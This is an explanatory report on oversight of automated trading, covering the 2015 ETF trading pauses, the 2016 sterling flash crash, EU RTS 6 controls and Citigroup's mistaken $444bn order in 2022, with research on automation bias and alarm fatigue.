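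Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints the summary of an SEC staff research note on the day. The largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 opened 5.2% below Friday's close, was down 7.8% by 9:35, and had recovered past its opening price by 9:40. Many smaller funds fared far worse. The limit up-limit down mechanism paused trading 1,278 times that day. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reported that 1,058 of those pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, a category made up mostly of exchange-traded funds. The affected products averaged more than three pauses each, while about 80% of exchange-traded products had none.

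A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds because trading firms can profit from any gap. Suppose the shares behind one unit of a fund are worth $100 and the unit trades at $80. A firm can buy the unit for $80, borrow the same shares and sell them for $100, and make nearly $20 once the prices meet. Its purchases push the fund's price back up. The firm has to be able to trade both the fund and the shares, though, and that morning several safeguards got in the way:

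- The New York Stock Exchange includes a manual step in its opening process, especially on volatile days. By 9:35 only 38% of the S&P 500 companies it listed had opened there. Their shares did trade elsewhere, but without an opening price from their main exchange.
- Another 220 pauses stopped trading in securities other than exchange-traded products, so a firm might be unable to sell some of what the fund held.
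- A separate rule restricted short sales, meaning sales of borrowed shares, in more than 2,000 securities whose prices had fallen sharply. Firms generally could sell these short only above the best bid, which made the second half of the trade slower and less certain.
- A pause in the fund itself could trap a firm that had just bought it.

A firm that can't complete both halves of the trade is betting on a price rather than correcting it. Many firms evidently declined to bet, since the funds' order books held less than a tenth of their usual quantity in the opening minutes.

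The bands also slowed the recovery. If the fund in the example reopened at $80 before 9:45, its upper band would be $88. To get back to $100, its price would have to rise to $88 and stay there for 15 seconds, and trading would then pause for another five minutes before the price could rise further. Browne (2015), an executive in charge of trading such funds, complained to the SEC about repeated halts and bands that delayed the return to fair value.

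Gerig and Murphy used public data on 926 funds to look for differences between those that paused and those that did not. The quarter of funds with the biggest jumps in volume were seven times more likely to pause than the quarter with the smallest. For drops in the order book the ratio was five, so heavy trading and missing liquidity both played a part. The funds that normally moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times more likely to pause than those that moved least closely with it. Even among 20 very similar funds of US shares, some paused and others did not. A statistical model with four factors separated these two groups perfectly, but two of the factors were that morning's volume and liquidity, so a supervisor could not have used the model the night before.

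### How a manual opening disarmed an automatic halt

The slow openings also left out-of-date prices in the official S&P 500 index, which used only prices from each company's listing exchange. Until a company's shares opened in New York, the index counted them at Friday's closing price. It therefore never showed a fall of more than 5.2%. The SEC staff, using live trades from all exchanges, put the fall in the value of the largest fund's shares at 8%.

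The market-wide circuit breaker takes effect when that index falls 7%, so it did not stop trading. It was working from old prices because people at the New York exchange had slowed down to be careful. A 15-minute halt would have stopped the funds and the shares they held together and given the exchange time to finish opening. It might also have alarmed investors further, and nobody can know which effect would have been larger.

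The exchanges later changed how the first reference price is set. According to a later SEC document, Amendment 10 to the plan uses the previous day's closing price when a security has no trades in its opening auction. A fund that closed at $100 on Friday and has no opening auction trades on Monday now starts with bands around $100, rather than around a price from a disorderly opening. But if there was real bad news over the weekend, Friday's price may be misleading. The amendment also didn't require trading in a fund and the shares it holds to pause at the same time.

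### The pound just after midnight

The third event began at seven minutes past midnight in London on 7 October 2016, early morning in Asia. The fullest account is *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017), from a committee of central banks at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The times below are London times, and the dollar prices come from a Thomson Reuters trading platform.

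| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 00:07:03 | Heavy selling begins with the pound at $1.26 |
| 00:07:13 | The *Financial Times* publishes an article about Brexit that early commentators blamed for the fall |
| 00:07:15 | The pound reaches $1.24, and CME pauses its sterling futures for 10 seconds |
| 00:07:29 | The futures reach their lower price limit, about $1.22 |
| 00:07:41 | The pound trades at $1.1491, almost 9% down |
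| 00:09:29 | CME halts the futures for two minutes |
| 00:11:57 | CME pauses the futures for another 10 seconds |
| About 00:20 | The pound settles about 2.2% below its starting price |

The fall from $1.26 to the lowest price took 38 seconds. The 66-second human response in the earlier invented example would have come 28 seconds after the low.

The first part of the fall was orderly, with many firms trading and bids and offers close together. The gap between them widened at about the moment Velocity Logic, CME's automatic check on sudden price moves, paused trading in CME's sterling futures. Over the next 26 seconds the pound lost a further 7%. Velocity Logic worked as designed, but the pound itself kept trading on dozens of other platforms.

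Some automated market makers checked their own prices against the CME price and used CME futures to offset the risk of the pounds they bought. They could do neither during the pause. Soon after trading resumed, the futures fell to their daily limit. For two minutes they could not trade below about $1.22, while pounds were trading elsewhere for much less. It was reasonable for a program that compared the two prices to treat one of them as wrong and stop quoting.

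BIS could not separate the effect of CME's 2016 pause from that of the sharp fall just before it, so the timing alone does not prove that the pause did harm. Harm is plausible, though, because CME normally handled only 5% to 10% of sterling trading in 2016, whereas its 2010 pause covered nearly all trading in S&P 500 futures.

Banks' hedging and customers' orders also pushed the pound down. A bank that has sold a customer protection against a fall in the pound loses money as the pound drops, so it sells pounds to offset the loss. Data from 12 large banks suggest that this hedging and customers' orders could have required up to £3.5bn of sales between the highest and lowest prices. Just over £2bn traded on CME and the Reuters platform in the ten minutes around the event. The banks would not have made all those sales, but even part of them was a lot for that time of day. The newspaper article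 explains little, since it appeared ten seconds after the selling began and contained no new information.

### The people on the night shift

At some institutions, the staff on duty in Asia had less experience of trading sterling. Firms told the committee that these staff were likely to have lower risk limits, less appetite for risk and less knowledge of which algorithms suited such conditions. Some traders also worried that dealing at prices so far from the previous ones might break conduct rules.

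This evidence is second-hand, and BIS did not measure how much inexperience mattered. Its statistics show only that the time of day mattered. During the day, the gap between bids and offers was 0.003 cents wider for each extra 0.1 cents of movement within a minute. At night it was 0.02 cents wider, nearly seven times as much, although these estimates are rough. The night-time pattern roughly accounts for how far the gap widened in the first minute of the event, but after that the gap widened more than the pattern predicts. Central Banking's *BoE paper scrutinises 2016 sterling flash crash* reported that a later Bank of England staff paper also found the last stages of the fall abnormal. Junior staff, the missing futures price and the banks' hedging could each explain some of the extra widening.

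More experienced traders could hardly have prevented a fall that took 38 seconds, but they might have shortened the disruption that followed. Firms that withdrew stayed out for two to 30 minutes. Some systems restarted automatically when conditions settled, but many needed a manager to override the stop, and a junior trader may not have that authority at midnight or may be slow to ask for it. Firms could write down in advance who may restart a system and what that person must check first.

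Good night cover is expensive. Currencies trade 132 hours a week, around the clock for five and a half days. Someone who works 40 hours covers less than a third of that, so keeping a single seat filled takes at least four people. Crypto markets never close, so covering them takes even more. A bank will naturally have its best sterling traders work during London's daytime, when most sterling trading happens. Giving the night shift tighter automatic limits is cheaper, but it also makes a firm's systems withdraw sooner.

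The Irish Times' *What caused October's sterling flash crash?* cites a *Financial Times* report that regulators were examining the activity of a Citi trader in Japan. Citi said its operations had functioned appropriately in a thin market. The central banks' committee, which did not examine individual conduct, found little or no hard data to support theories of manipulation or a mistyped order, but could not rule them out.

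Reviewing the trades afterwards was difficult too. Firms had no agreed way to determine the lowest price of the night, which some derivatives contracts depended on, and they feared that agreeing on one might breach competition law. They cancelled or repriced some trades, usually by private agreement. No exchange could set a single cutoff for cancelling everyone's trades, whereas the US share exchanges had set one on the evening of the 2010 crash.

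### When fast traders stay and when they leave

Gerig and Murphy cite papers by Brogaard and co-authors and by Raman, Robe and Yadav as evidence that fast traders can either reduce volatility during market stress or make it worse. The events of 2014 and 2016 suggest some of the conditions that determine which effect they have.

In the Treasury market, principal trading firms as a group kept quoting on both sides throughout. Futures trading never paused, prices moved in small steps, and it was a busy time of day. In sterling, some firms kept quoting at wider prices, but others stopped altogether. The BIS says automated market makers typically stop because they have lost more than a set amount, or because the prices they receive look stale, too far apart or out of line with the market. These programs also react to each other's quotes, so one firm's withdrawal can trigger the next. Fast traders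 seem to keep supplying liquidity while they have a price they trust and a way to offset their risk, and to stop when they lose either. The two events support this only loosely because they differed in so many ways.

In the speech *Market Functioning*, the Bank of England's head of markets noted that both human and automated traders withdrew from sterling (Salmon, 2017). Many institutions told the committee that they were content to have stayed out, even though anyone who bought pounds near the bottom could have profited within minutes.

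### Who could see the market, and who could stop it

| | Treasuries, 2014 | Exchange-traded funds, 2015 | Sterling, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was anyone watching? | Yes, on a busy US morning; some firms switched to manual trading | Yes; people were helping to open shares in New York | Yes, but at some firms the staff had less experience of sterling |
| Could they see the whole market? | No; much of the futures order book was hidden, and trading was split between venues | No; the main index still used some of Friday's prices | No; trading was spread over dozens of platforms |
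| Could one body halt all of it? | No; CME could stop only the futures | A common rule could, but its trigger used the outdated index | No; CME could stop only its own futures |

People were monitoring the markets in all three events, so more monitoring alone would not have helped much. Better information might have helped, and it would have been easiest to provide in 2015, because an index that used live prices from every exchange would have shown the 8% fall as it happened.

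Outside the share market, it is harder to give one body the power to halt all trading. Currency platforms are not required to install circuit breakers, nor market makers to keep quoting, so each firm decides for itself when to stop. BIS warned that firms might respond to the sterling event by making their systems withdraw earlier, which would protect each firm but leave fewer buyers the next time.

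## European rules that put times on oversight

European law gives firms less discretion over algorithmic trading in shares, bonds or derivatives than in the currency market. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms and trading venues, has applied since 3 January 2018. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known in the industry as RTS 6, sets out the detailed duties of firms that trade by algorithm.

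RTS 6 sets times for most levels of oversight, from immediate order cancellation to an annual review. It binds firms directly throughout the EU. The UK kept it after leaving, and its regulator, the FCA, publishes nearly identical wording in *Resilience of Trading Systems*.

### When a trader's approval changes nothing

MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer automatically determines individual parameters of orders "with limited or no human intervention". These parameters include whether to place an order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. Some firms have a trader approve every order before it is sent, and they might argue that this is more than limited intervention, so the rules on algorithmic trading don't apply to them.

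ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, rejected this argument in its February 2026 *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. It reasoned that a computer has still set part of an order even if a person approves it. On this reading, trading falls outside the definition of algorithmic trading only if people determine every parameter. Some routine uses of computers don't count, such as only routing an order to an exchange, confirming it or processing the completed trade.

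Three invented cases show where the line falls. In each, a model finds that a share looks cheap:

- The model sends a message to a trader, who decides to buy 10,000 shares, chooses a price and enters the order by hand. This is not algorithmic trading.
- The trader decides to buy 10,000 shares but gives the order to a program that splits it up over the afternoon. This is algorithmic trading, because the program chooses the size and timing of each piece.
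- The model fills in an order for 10,000 shares at €20.05, and the trader clicks "approve". This is also algorithmic trading, however carefully the trader studies the order.

In the third case the trader is what Baum and Laux call a gate, because no order is sent until the trader clicks. The firm still needs the same automatic limits, live monitoring and kill switch as a firm whose program trades without human approval. The same reasoning would apply to an AI agent that drafts orders for a person to approve.

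ESMA's reading stretches the text slightly, because "limited" intervention excludes very little if it covers approving every order. The briefing is not binding, so a firm could contest it. But the reading fits the purpose of the rules. ESMA sees the risk in the parameters that a computer determines, and a trader who approves hundreds of orders a day can easily miss a wrong one.

A firm that falls outside the definition of algorithmic trading does not have to run the pre-trade controls in RTS 6, although ESMA still expects it to guard against mistaken orders. RTS 6 also exempts algorithms from its testing requirements if they only make investment decisions and people execute the orders without automation. ESMA says, however, that professional trading without any algorithm is now the exception.

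### Six controls and their clocks

| Control in RTS 6 | Time in the legal text | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade controls (Article 15) | Before the order enters the market; every order sent counts towards the limits immediately | How tight the limits are |
| Real-time monitoring (Article 16) | An alert within five seconds of the event; action "as soon as possible" | How many seconds or minutes the person may take |
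| Kill functionality (Article 12) | Immediate cancellation of waiting orders | How soon someone decides to use it |
| Post-trade controls (Article 17) | Continuous, with exposure available in real time | How soon the firm acts when a control is triggered |
| Market-abuse surveillance (Article 13) | An alert by the start of the next trading day, or by its end if people do part of the work manually | How soon anyone reviews the alert |
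| Self-assessment (Article 9) | Once a year | How soon the firm corrects what it finds |

The pre-trade controls cap the price, value and size of orders and the number of messages a firm can send. RTS 6 also requires a throttle that counts how many times a trading strategy has run. After a set number of repetitions, the throttle automatically disables the system until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

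Knight Capital's router averaged about 1,500 executions a second in 2012. Even a throttle of 100,000 repetitions across the whole router would have stopped it in a little over a minute. ESMA adds that when a program splits up a large order, the firm must compare the running total with the original quantity as well as check each small order, so that a program stuck in a loop can't keep trading. Knight didn't compare the orders leaving its router with the original quantities.

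Under RTS 6, a firm may send an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function has to verify the request, and a designated person has to authorize it. Under these rules, colleagues' silence would not have justified lifting the blocks at Goldman Sachs in 2013. ESMA separately requires hard blocks and recommends soft ones.

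### Five seconds for the alert

Two sets of people must monitor algorithmic trading in real time whenever a firm is sending orders. One is the trader in charge of the algorithm, who knows what it is supposed to do. The other is the risk management function or a separate risk control function that doesn't report to the trader and can challenge the trader. ESMA doesn't regard the head of the trading desk as independent enough for the second role. It also thinks an IT department normally lacks the power to challenge a trader, even though IT staff may understand the program best.

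A trading firm's monitoring system must produce an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. This limit applies only to the alert. The firm must then act "as soon as possible", but the European Commission says in the regulation's introduction that firms may take account of what is reasonable in efficiency and cost for the people and systems involved.

In the earlier invented example, the person on duty took a minute to decide, and the firm built up $66m of unwanted trades. If the person had taken ten minutes, the total would have reached $606m, and the alert would still have met the legal deadline. A regulator could argue afterwards that ten minutes was too long, but the law sets no specific time limit for the decision.

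A fixed deadline for the human response would have drawbacks too. If staff had 30 seconds to act on every alert, they would probably halt many healthy systems because they had no time to check, and some of those halts would interrupt hedges. A firm can set deadlines for its own particular alerts more easily than a regulator can set one for the whole industry. In the US, Rule 15c3-5 doesn't set a time limit in seconds even for the alert.

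It can also be unclear when the five seconds begin. Suppose a program starts buying by mistake at 10:00:00. The position grows until it crosses the monitoring system's threshold at 10:01:30, and an alert appears two seconds later. The alert is 87 seconds late if the relevant event is the first wrong order, but on time if it is the crossing of the threshold. *Insights into UK investment firms’ efforts to comply with MiFID II*, a University of Southampton study, paraphrases the rule as five seconds from the detection of potentially disorderly trading. The legal text does not mention detection, and under the paraphrase a firm with a slow detector could comply.

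RTS 6 also addresses the kind of night-shift problem that firms described after the sterling crash. Exchanges and regulators must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times. The firm must periodically test its contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency.

### One decision, but not necessarily one button

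Article 12 requires every firm covered by RTS 6 to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every venue. The cancellation must be immediate once the firm decides to use it, but the firm still has to make that decision. To cancel selectively, the firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Compliance staff need either direct access to the cancellation function or constant contact with someone who has it.

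Large firms often run several trading systems, but ESMA said in *Kill functionality* (2017) that they don't have to connect them all to a single button. A firm may combine switches with procedures that suit its systems, as long as a single decision can withdraw all its orders, or any subset of them, at once.

That answer saves firms from an expensive rebuild, but procedures take time. Suppose a firm has separate systems for shares, bonds and futures, each with its own switch and operator. If the head of risk phones the operators one after another and each call takes 20 seconds, the last system stops a minute after the decision. An open line to all three would be much faster. The firm could describe either arrangement as one decision, but only the open line comes close to an immediate withdrawal.

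Article 12 covers only orders that are already waiting. Article 14, on business continuity, requires the firm to be able to shut down the program that sends orders. It also requires staff training, a policy on when to use the kill function, and another way to manage the remaining orders and positions. The firm must be able to shut down without causing disorderly trading, and must test these arrangements every year.

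Post-trade controls run throughout the trading day. The firm must monitor its exposure continuously and be able to calculate it in real time, for itself and for each trader and client. Goldman's half-hourly calculation of its capital use in 2013 would fall far short of this. The firm must also compare its own records with those of its exchanges and brokers, in real time if they supply the data that quickly. If a post-trade control is triggered, the firm may have to adjust or shut down the algorithm, which can prevent further trades.

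### Why abuse surveillance runs on a slower clock

Article 13, which covers market manipulation such as spoofing, gives firms far longer. Their surveillance systems must replay orders and trades after the event and produce alerts by the start of the next trading day. If a program places suspicious orders on a Friday morning, the alert is due by the start of trading on Monday. Staff then investigate, and the compliance function decides whether to report the matter to the exchange or the regulator.

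Staffing slows reviews more than software does. A-Team Insight's *Real-Time Surveillance is Still a Misnomer, but AI is Shortening the Window* reports a discussion between Jason Shiu, a surveillance manager at the fund company Vanguard, and Justin Nathan, head of surveillance at the trading firm DimeTrades. Modern systems can raise an alert the second a trade executes, but few firms have anyone free to read it. A lone compliance officer at a small firm may have to put money-laundering checks first. "Many firms would be glad to reach T+10, let alone T+0," Nathan said, meaning a review ten days after the trade instead of on the same day.

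A surveillance team that can review 150 alerts a day and normally receives 120 would need ten working days of spare capacity to clear an extra 300 from one turbulent day. Hiring for the peaks is difficult because they are hard to predict. Shiu's team prepared for a surge in bond-market alerts in April, after US tariff announcements, but the surge came a month later and had other causes.

Even a fully staffed team would have a reason to wait. A surveillance specialist told the Southampton researcher that he preferred next-day review because he could see what happened before and after the suspicious trade. For example, a trader might buy a share repeatedly and push its price up from $40 to $41. Nobody can tell at that moment whether the buying is manipulation or ordinary investment. It looks like manipulation if the trader then sells everything at $41 and the price drops back, but like an ordinary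 investment if the trader keeps the shares for a month.

A malfunctioning system has to be stopped immediately because the loss grows every second, and whoever stops it doesn't need to know why it failed. A next-day alert would have been useless at Knight. Suspected manipulation needs a slower review because it requires a judgment about the trader's purpose. An instant verdict would often be wrong, and a hasty accusation can harm an innocent trader.

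Live monitoring and later review for market abuse overlap when a program manipulates the market, because it can keep doing so until someone turns it off. If it spoofs 40 times a day, it will have done so 40 times by a review the next morning and 400 times by a review after ten trading days. ESMA tells firms to consider the risk of abuse when they monitor live alerts. Staff who see a program sending and cancelling large orders in an odd pattern can pause it before investigators decide whether it was manipulating the market.

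Shiu and Nathan expect AI agents to take over the first sorting of alerts, leaving people with the harder cases. That could shorten the queue, but people would still need to see what happened next. Both opposed letting agents change the alert thresholds unsupervised. They are two practitioners who were giving their opinions at an industry event, but they had little reason to exaggerate how far behind their profession is.

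Surveillance also fails when the data is incomplete, however much time reviewers have. *AI in Compliance Monitoring* (Williams, 2024) describes two American cases. In May 2024 the CFTC imposed a $200m penalty on J.P. Morgan Securities, alleging that badly configured data feeds had kept large numbers of orders out of its surveillance systems. In 2023 it ordered Goldman Sachs to pay $3m over trading in contracts on a European futures exchange. It found that a fast control, meant to suspend trading in volatile conditions, had malfunctioned, and that the slower surveillance afterwards was using the wrong settlement periods for gasoil futures. RTS 6 requires firms to compare their own trading logs with outside records as soon as practicable, which is meant to prevent gaps of this kind.

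### The annual review

A firm must review its algorithms, approval procedures, continuity plans and overall compliance once a year. The risk management function writes a report on the review, internal auditors check it if the firm has any, and senior management approves it. ESMA wants the report to state, article by article, whether the firm complies with RTS 6. This should make missing controls harder to overlook than they were in Knight's reviews.

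The review includes a stress test, in which the firm must run its systems at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. The test must also show that the controls, including the kill function and the live alerts, still work under that load. A test like this might have exposed the delays in Knight's monitoring tool.

Testing at double the recent peak may not be enough. During the Treasury episode of 2014, trading volume rose to between six and ten times its average. A firm whose busiest recent day was three times its average would test at six times the average, the bottom of that range. A firm that had just been through six quiet months would test at even less.

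### How UK firms complied

The Southampton study is a rare look at these rules in practice, based on interviews with 19 people in the spring and summer of 2021. Thirteen held senior positions at investment firms, three were regulators, and the others were surveillance or algorithmic trading specialists. Most understood RTS 6 well and supported its aims, and their firms had generally tried to comply, but the controls they described varied widely.

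Some firms had a kill switch built into the automated system, while others relied on a chain of people who would step in early. One manager said his firm had no kill switch as such because it didn't trade for its own account. That was a poor reason if the firm used algorithms for its clients, since Article 12 also covers clients' orders. None of the interviewees talked about who had access to the switch. The study suggests that these firms may never have used one, even in a test, but notes that the interviewees may have been unwilling to discuss it.

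Few of them were impressed by live monitoring. One manager called his firm's in-house tool "quite a crude surveillance tool" because it looked only for rapid increases in activity. Another admitted that his firm had slowed some algorithms to avoid the more onerous requirements. Slowing an algorithm reduces the harm it can do, because a fault builds up less exposure each second, but some of that benefit is lost if the firm then watches the algorithm less closely and takes longer to notice a fault.

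RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of the firm's algorithms. A senior compliance officer thought very few people outside the trading desk and the developers could explain, even in basic terms, what each algorithm did. Another pointed out that compliance staff who rely on the programmer's explanation do not provide an independent check. He preferred to recruit people who had worked as traders or programmers. An interviewee said that management at one firm hired consultants about a month before the rules took effect and asked them for the minimum.

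Interviewees said little about price caps and other pre-trade limits. The study offers several explanations, including that firms had set the limits too loosely to cause friction, but describes this as speculation. Firms should now be able to check this themselves, because ESMA expects them to record how often each control is triggered.

The sample was small and came from the researcher's own professional contacts, and some of the people he approached refused to take part, so it can't show how common any of these weaknesses were. But later official work found a similar mixture. On 21 August 2025, the FCA published a review of firms that trade with their own money, according to Charles Russell Speechlys' *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls*. Most of the firms understood their duties under RTS 6, but compliance varied significantly even after the FCA allowed for differences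 in size and complexity, as the law firm CMS reported in *FCA: Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*.

A 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets prompted ESMA and national regulators to check firms' pre-trade controls in 2024. Most firms had the controls, but they set and governed them in different ways, and not always robustly.

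## Citigroup's mistaken order of May 2022

The Nordic flash crash that prompted ESMA's review began at a trading desk in London. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets, the US bank's international trading firm, meant to sell shares worth $58m but created an order to sell $444bn. Automatic controls blocked more than half of it, and an algorithm began selling the rest a little at a time. The trader cancelled the order about 14 minutes later, after Citigroup had sold $1.4bn of shares.

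Two UK regulators investigated, and the fullest accounts are the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). The PRA is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. Neither notice attributes any of the accident to AI, but the case is a useful test of human approval because a person had to confirm the order before it could be sent.

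### How $58m became $444bn

A client wanted to sell 24,800 futures contracts on the MSCI World index, which tracks shares in many countries. The trade would expose Citigroup to a fall in share prices, so the trader prepared to sell European shares to offset part of the risk. A spreadsheet tool for listing the shares to sell was unavailable that morning, so the trader entered the order directly into PTE, the desk's order management system.

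PTE had two boxes for the size of a basket of shares, one for its value in dollars and one for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units box instead of the dollar box. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the basket was more than 7,000 times too large. It contained orders for 349 different stocks in 13 countries.

A field on the same screen should have exposed the mistake by multiplying the units by the index price. But the price feed was down, so PTE used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them. An empty field would have been safer because it would have given the trader a reason to look elsewhere.

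### Fourteen minutes

| Time in London | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | The team that monitors orders from Citigroup's own desks hands over to another team because of staff leave |
| 08:54 | The trader enters the basket |
| 08:56 | PTE shows 711 warnings; the trader overrides those that allow it and confirms the order |
| 08:56:40 | The algorithm starts work, and 284 alerts about large orders appear within six seconds |
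| About 08:58 | European share indices begin to drop sharply |
| 09:07 | The trader notices an unexpected position on a risk screen |
| 09:10:30 | After several attempts, the trader cancels the order |
| 09:31 | A second monitoring team emails the first about the alerts |

London's stock market was closed for a public holiday, so trading across Europe was thin. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes. Stockholm's main index fell 8% at one point but was down only 1.2% by 10:42 London time, according to Cyprus Mail's *Brief crash hits European stocks in holiday-thinned trading* (2022). Belgium's main index lost more than 5%, Fortune (2022) reported. BloombergQuint's *Citi's Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* noted that €378m of shares traded on Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges in eight minutes, about five times the average.

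*Citi behind trade that caused brief European share plunge* (Jacobsen, Skydsgaard and Cruise, 2022) reported that Citigroup had confirmed its role and that Nasdaq saw no reason to cancel trades. Investors who had sold near the bottom therefore got no relief of the kind US exchanges gave after the 2010 crash. Citigroup lost $48m, or about 3.4% of what it had sold.

Citigroup's sales of $1.4bn in 13 minutes and 50 seconds averaged $1.7m a second. Detection took about ten minutes, and the trader then took roughly three and a half more to find the error and cancel the order. At that average rate, the 66-second response in the earlier invented example would have limited sales to about $110m.

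The trader found the mistake almost by chance, after opening the risk screen to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The trader expected a position of plus $1.075bn, but the screen showed minus $800m and the figure was growing quickly.

### The limits that held and the one that was missing

| Stage | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The basket in PTE | 349 | $444bn |
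| Stopped by PTE's hard blocks | 58 | $248bn |
| Rejected on entry to the electronic trading system | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163bn |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

PTE had two hard blocks, which stopped any single order above $2bn or 200 million shares. The average order in the basket was worth about $1.3bn, so most of the orders passed. The next seven failed because data was missing and markets were closed for the holiday, which was partly luck.

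Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved 15% from its level when the order arrived. It suspended only eight orders. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since. At 5%, the control would have suspended more orders and reduced the sales.

The algorithm's schedule also limited the damage, although nobody had designed it to. The algorithm spread each order over the rest of the day according to how much of that share usually traded at each hour, so it sold less than 1% of the $189bn it received. Its use of historical averages gave the trader time to find the error, whereas the selling program in the 2010 flash crash set its pace by current volume and sped up as the panic grew.

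The desk lacked a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had a $4bn block since May 2013, but the bank never extended it to London. The FCA concluded that this block would have prevented the incident. A second missing control, which would have rejected any order larger than 95% of a share's average daily volume, would also have prevented it. Citigroup already applied that limit to orders that bypassed its algorithms.

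Citigroup added both controls in London on 13 May 2022, eleven days after the accident. It also cut the limit on a single order from $2bn to $250m and returned the price control to 5%. A $4bn basket limit is still about 69 times the size of the intended trade, because a hard block must allow the largest legitimate order. A mistaken $3bn basket of small orders would stay under that limit, so a firm would depend on its soft blocks and the person who reads them to catch the error.

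### A person who approved the order

The trader was a gate in Baum and Laux's terms, because nothing would have reached the market without the trader's clicks. The trader had three opportunities to stop, and the first was the screen showing the false −58,000,000.

The second was a pop-up box with 711 warnings, of which 65 were hard blocks and the rest soft. The box showed 18 lines at a time, so reading them all would have meant going through 40 screens. It offered two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader chose the first without scrolling down.

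One of the soft blocks, which applied to any basket worth more than $100m, took effect. Its message was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure, only a notice that the basket's value could not be found "due to lack of market data". Missing data had now weakened two checks that should have been independent.

The last box was short and correctly showed 291 orders with a total value of about $196bn, more than 3,000 times the intended amount. The trader clicked "OK". This is the most troubling of the three clicks, because the design of the long list can't explain it. A better list of warnings would probably have helped, but a trader who had just dismissed 646 soft warnings had little reason to expect anything new from one more box.

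### The teams that watched the orders

Live monitoring also failed. The 284 alerts appeared within seconds, so the five-second limit in European rules would have made no difference. The screen that displayed them also showed that one trader on one desk had sent all the orders. But the team covering the screen, which normally looked after orders from outside clients, had taken over the screen eight minutes earlier and did not escalate the alerts.

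When the market dropped, the same team answered clients' questions, phoned other trading desks and searched news services for the cause. It didn't learn that the cause was Citigroup's own order until a senior manager told it after the cancellation. The team was also covering the work of another team, which was understaffed and had had one post vacant for a year.

A second team monitored all of Citigroup's markets for disorderly trading. Its software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, so the team missed most of the order's value. The team emailed the covering team at 09:31, received no reply, and tried again four hours later. Even a prompt email would have been a poor way to stop an order selling $1.7m a second. Both teams needed a rule requiring them to telephone a trader immediately when that trader placed a burst of large orders.

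### Automation bias, vigilance and too many alarms

Psychologists have studied these failures since long before electronic trading. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid in place of one's own checks. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) on students monitoring instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a highly reliable computer aid that occasionally failed to report an event shown on the instruments. Students without the aid noticed 97% of these events, while students with it noticed 59%. When the instruments contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid about 65% of the time.

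Citigroup's trader similarly trusted one field when others on the screen contradicted it. Students in a laboratory have less experience than traders and much less at stake, so the percentages may not carry over, but the basic error probably does. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in a related 1998 experiment that professional pilots made the same error.

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare, declines quickly. Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes an experiment prompted by the work of wartime radar operators. People watched a clock hand that moved one step a second and pressed a key on the rare occasions when it jumped two steps. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three half-hours.

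Falling vigilance is a poor explanation for Citigroup's monitoring failure. The covering team had been responsible for the screen for only eight minutes when the alerts appeared, and it soon had too much to do. Mackworth's result is more relevant to a quiet night shift, when someone watches a normally working system for hours. Even there the comparison is loose, because a trading supervisor usually has alarms and other tasks, while Mackworth's subjects only had a clock to watch.

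Research on alarms applies more closely to the pop-up box. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of hospital software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions. Clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings. Many overrides were reasonable because the doctor had information about the patient that the software lacked. But people who dismiss harmless warnings all day may dismiss a serious one in the same way.

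Suppose a trading desk sees ten warning boxes a day and makes one serious mistake every 500 working days. Then only one box in 5,000 concerns a serious mistake. If reading each box takes a minute, the desk spends about 83 hours reading to catch that mistake. That is very little time for a bank to spend avoiding a $48m loss. But a trader who has dismissed thousands of boxes without harm has learned that reading them is a waste of time. Telling staff to be more careful won't change that for long. The firm has to remove needless warnings or make the serious ones look different.

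There is some direct evidence of this at Citigroup, though it comes from one person's account. In November 2020, 18 months before the accident, another trade on the same desk went slightly wrong after a trader closed the same warning box. The trader explained that the box appeared frequently, often because of problems with market data.

### Warnings that the bank already had

Citigroup's slower reviews had already found much of what later went wrong. In August 2020 its internal auditors reported that nobody in the region checked whether traders were overriding soft blocks appropriately in PTE or another system, and warned that mistaken orders might disrupt the market. That month the PRA wrote to the firms it regulates, including Citigroup, about the importance of hard and soft blocks on large trades.

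Between January 2020 and February 2021, equity derivatives traders changed one control on trade size about 985 times without the required approval, because they didn't know they needed it. Thirty-one of those changes raised the limit.

In May 2021, Citigroup's systems began sending duplicate orders for one share at about 600 a second. A software bug had switched off the check for duplicates, which also generated the alerts, so the people monitoring the algorithm received none. The exchange noticed first, at 2:27 p.m., and staff stopped the orders 18 minutes later, after more than a million had been sent.

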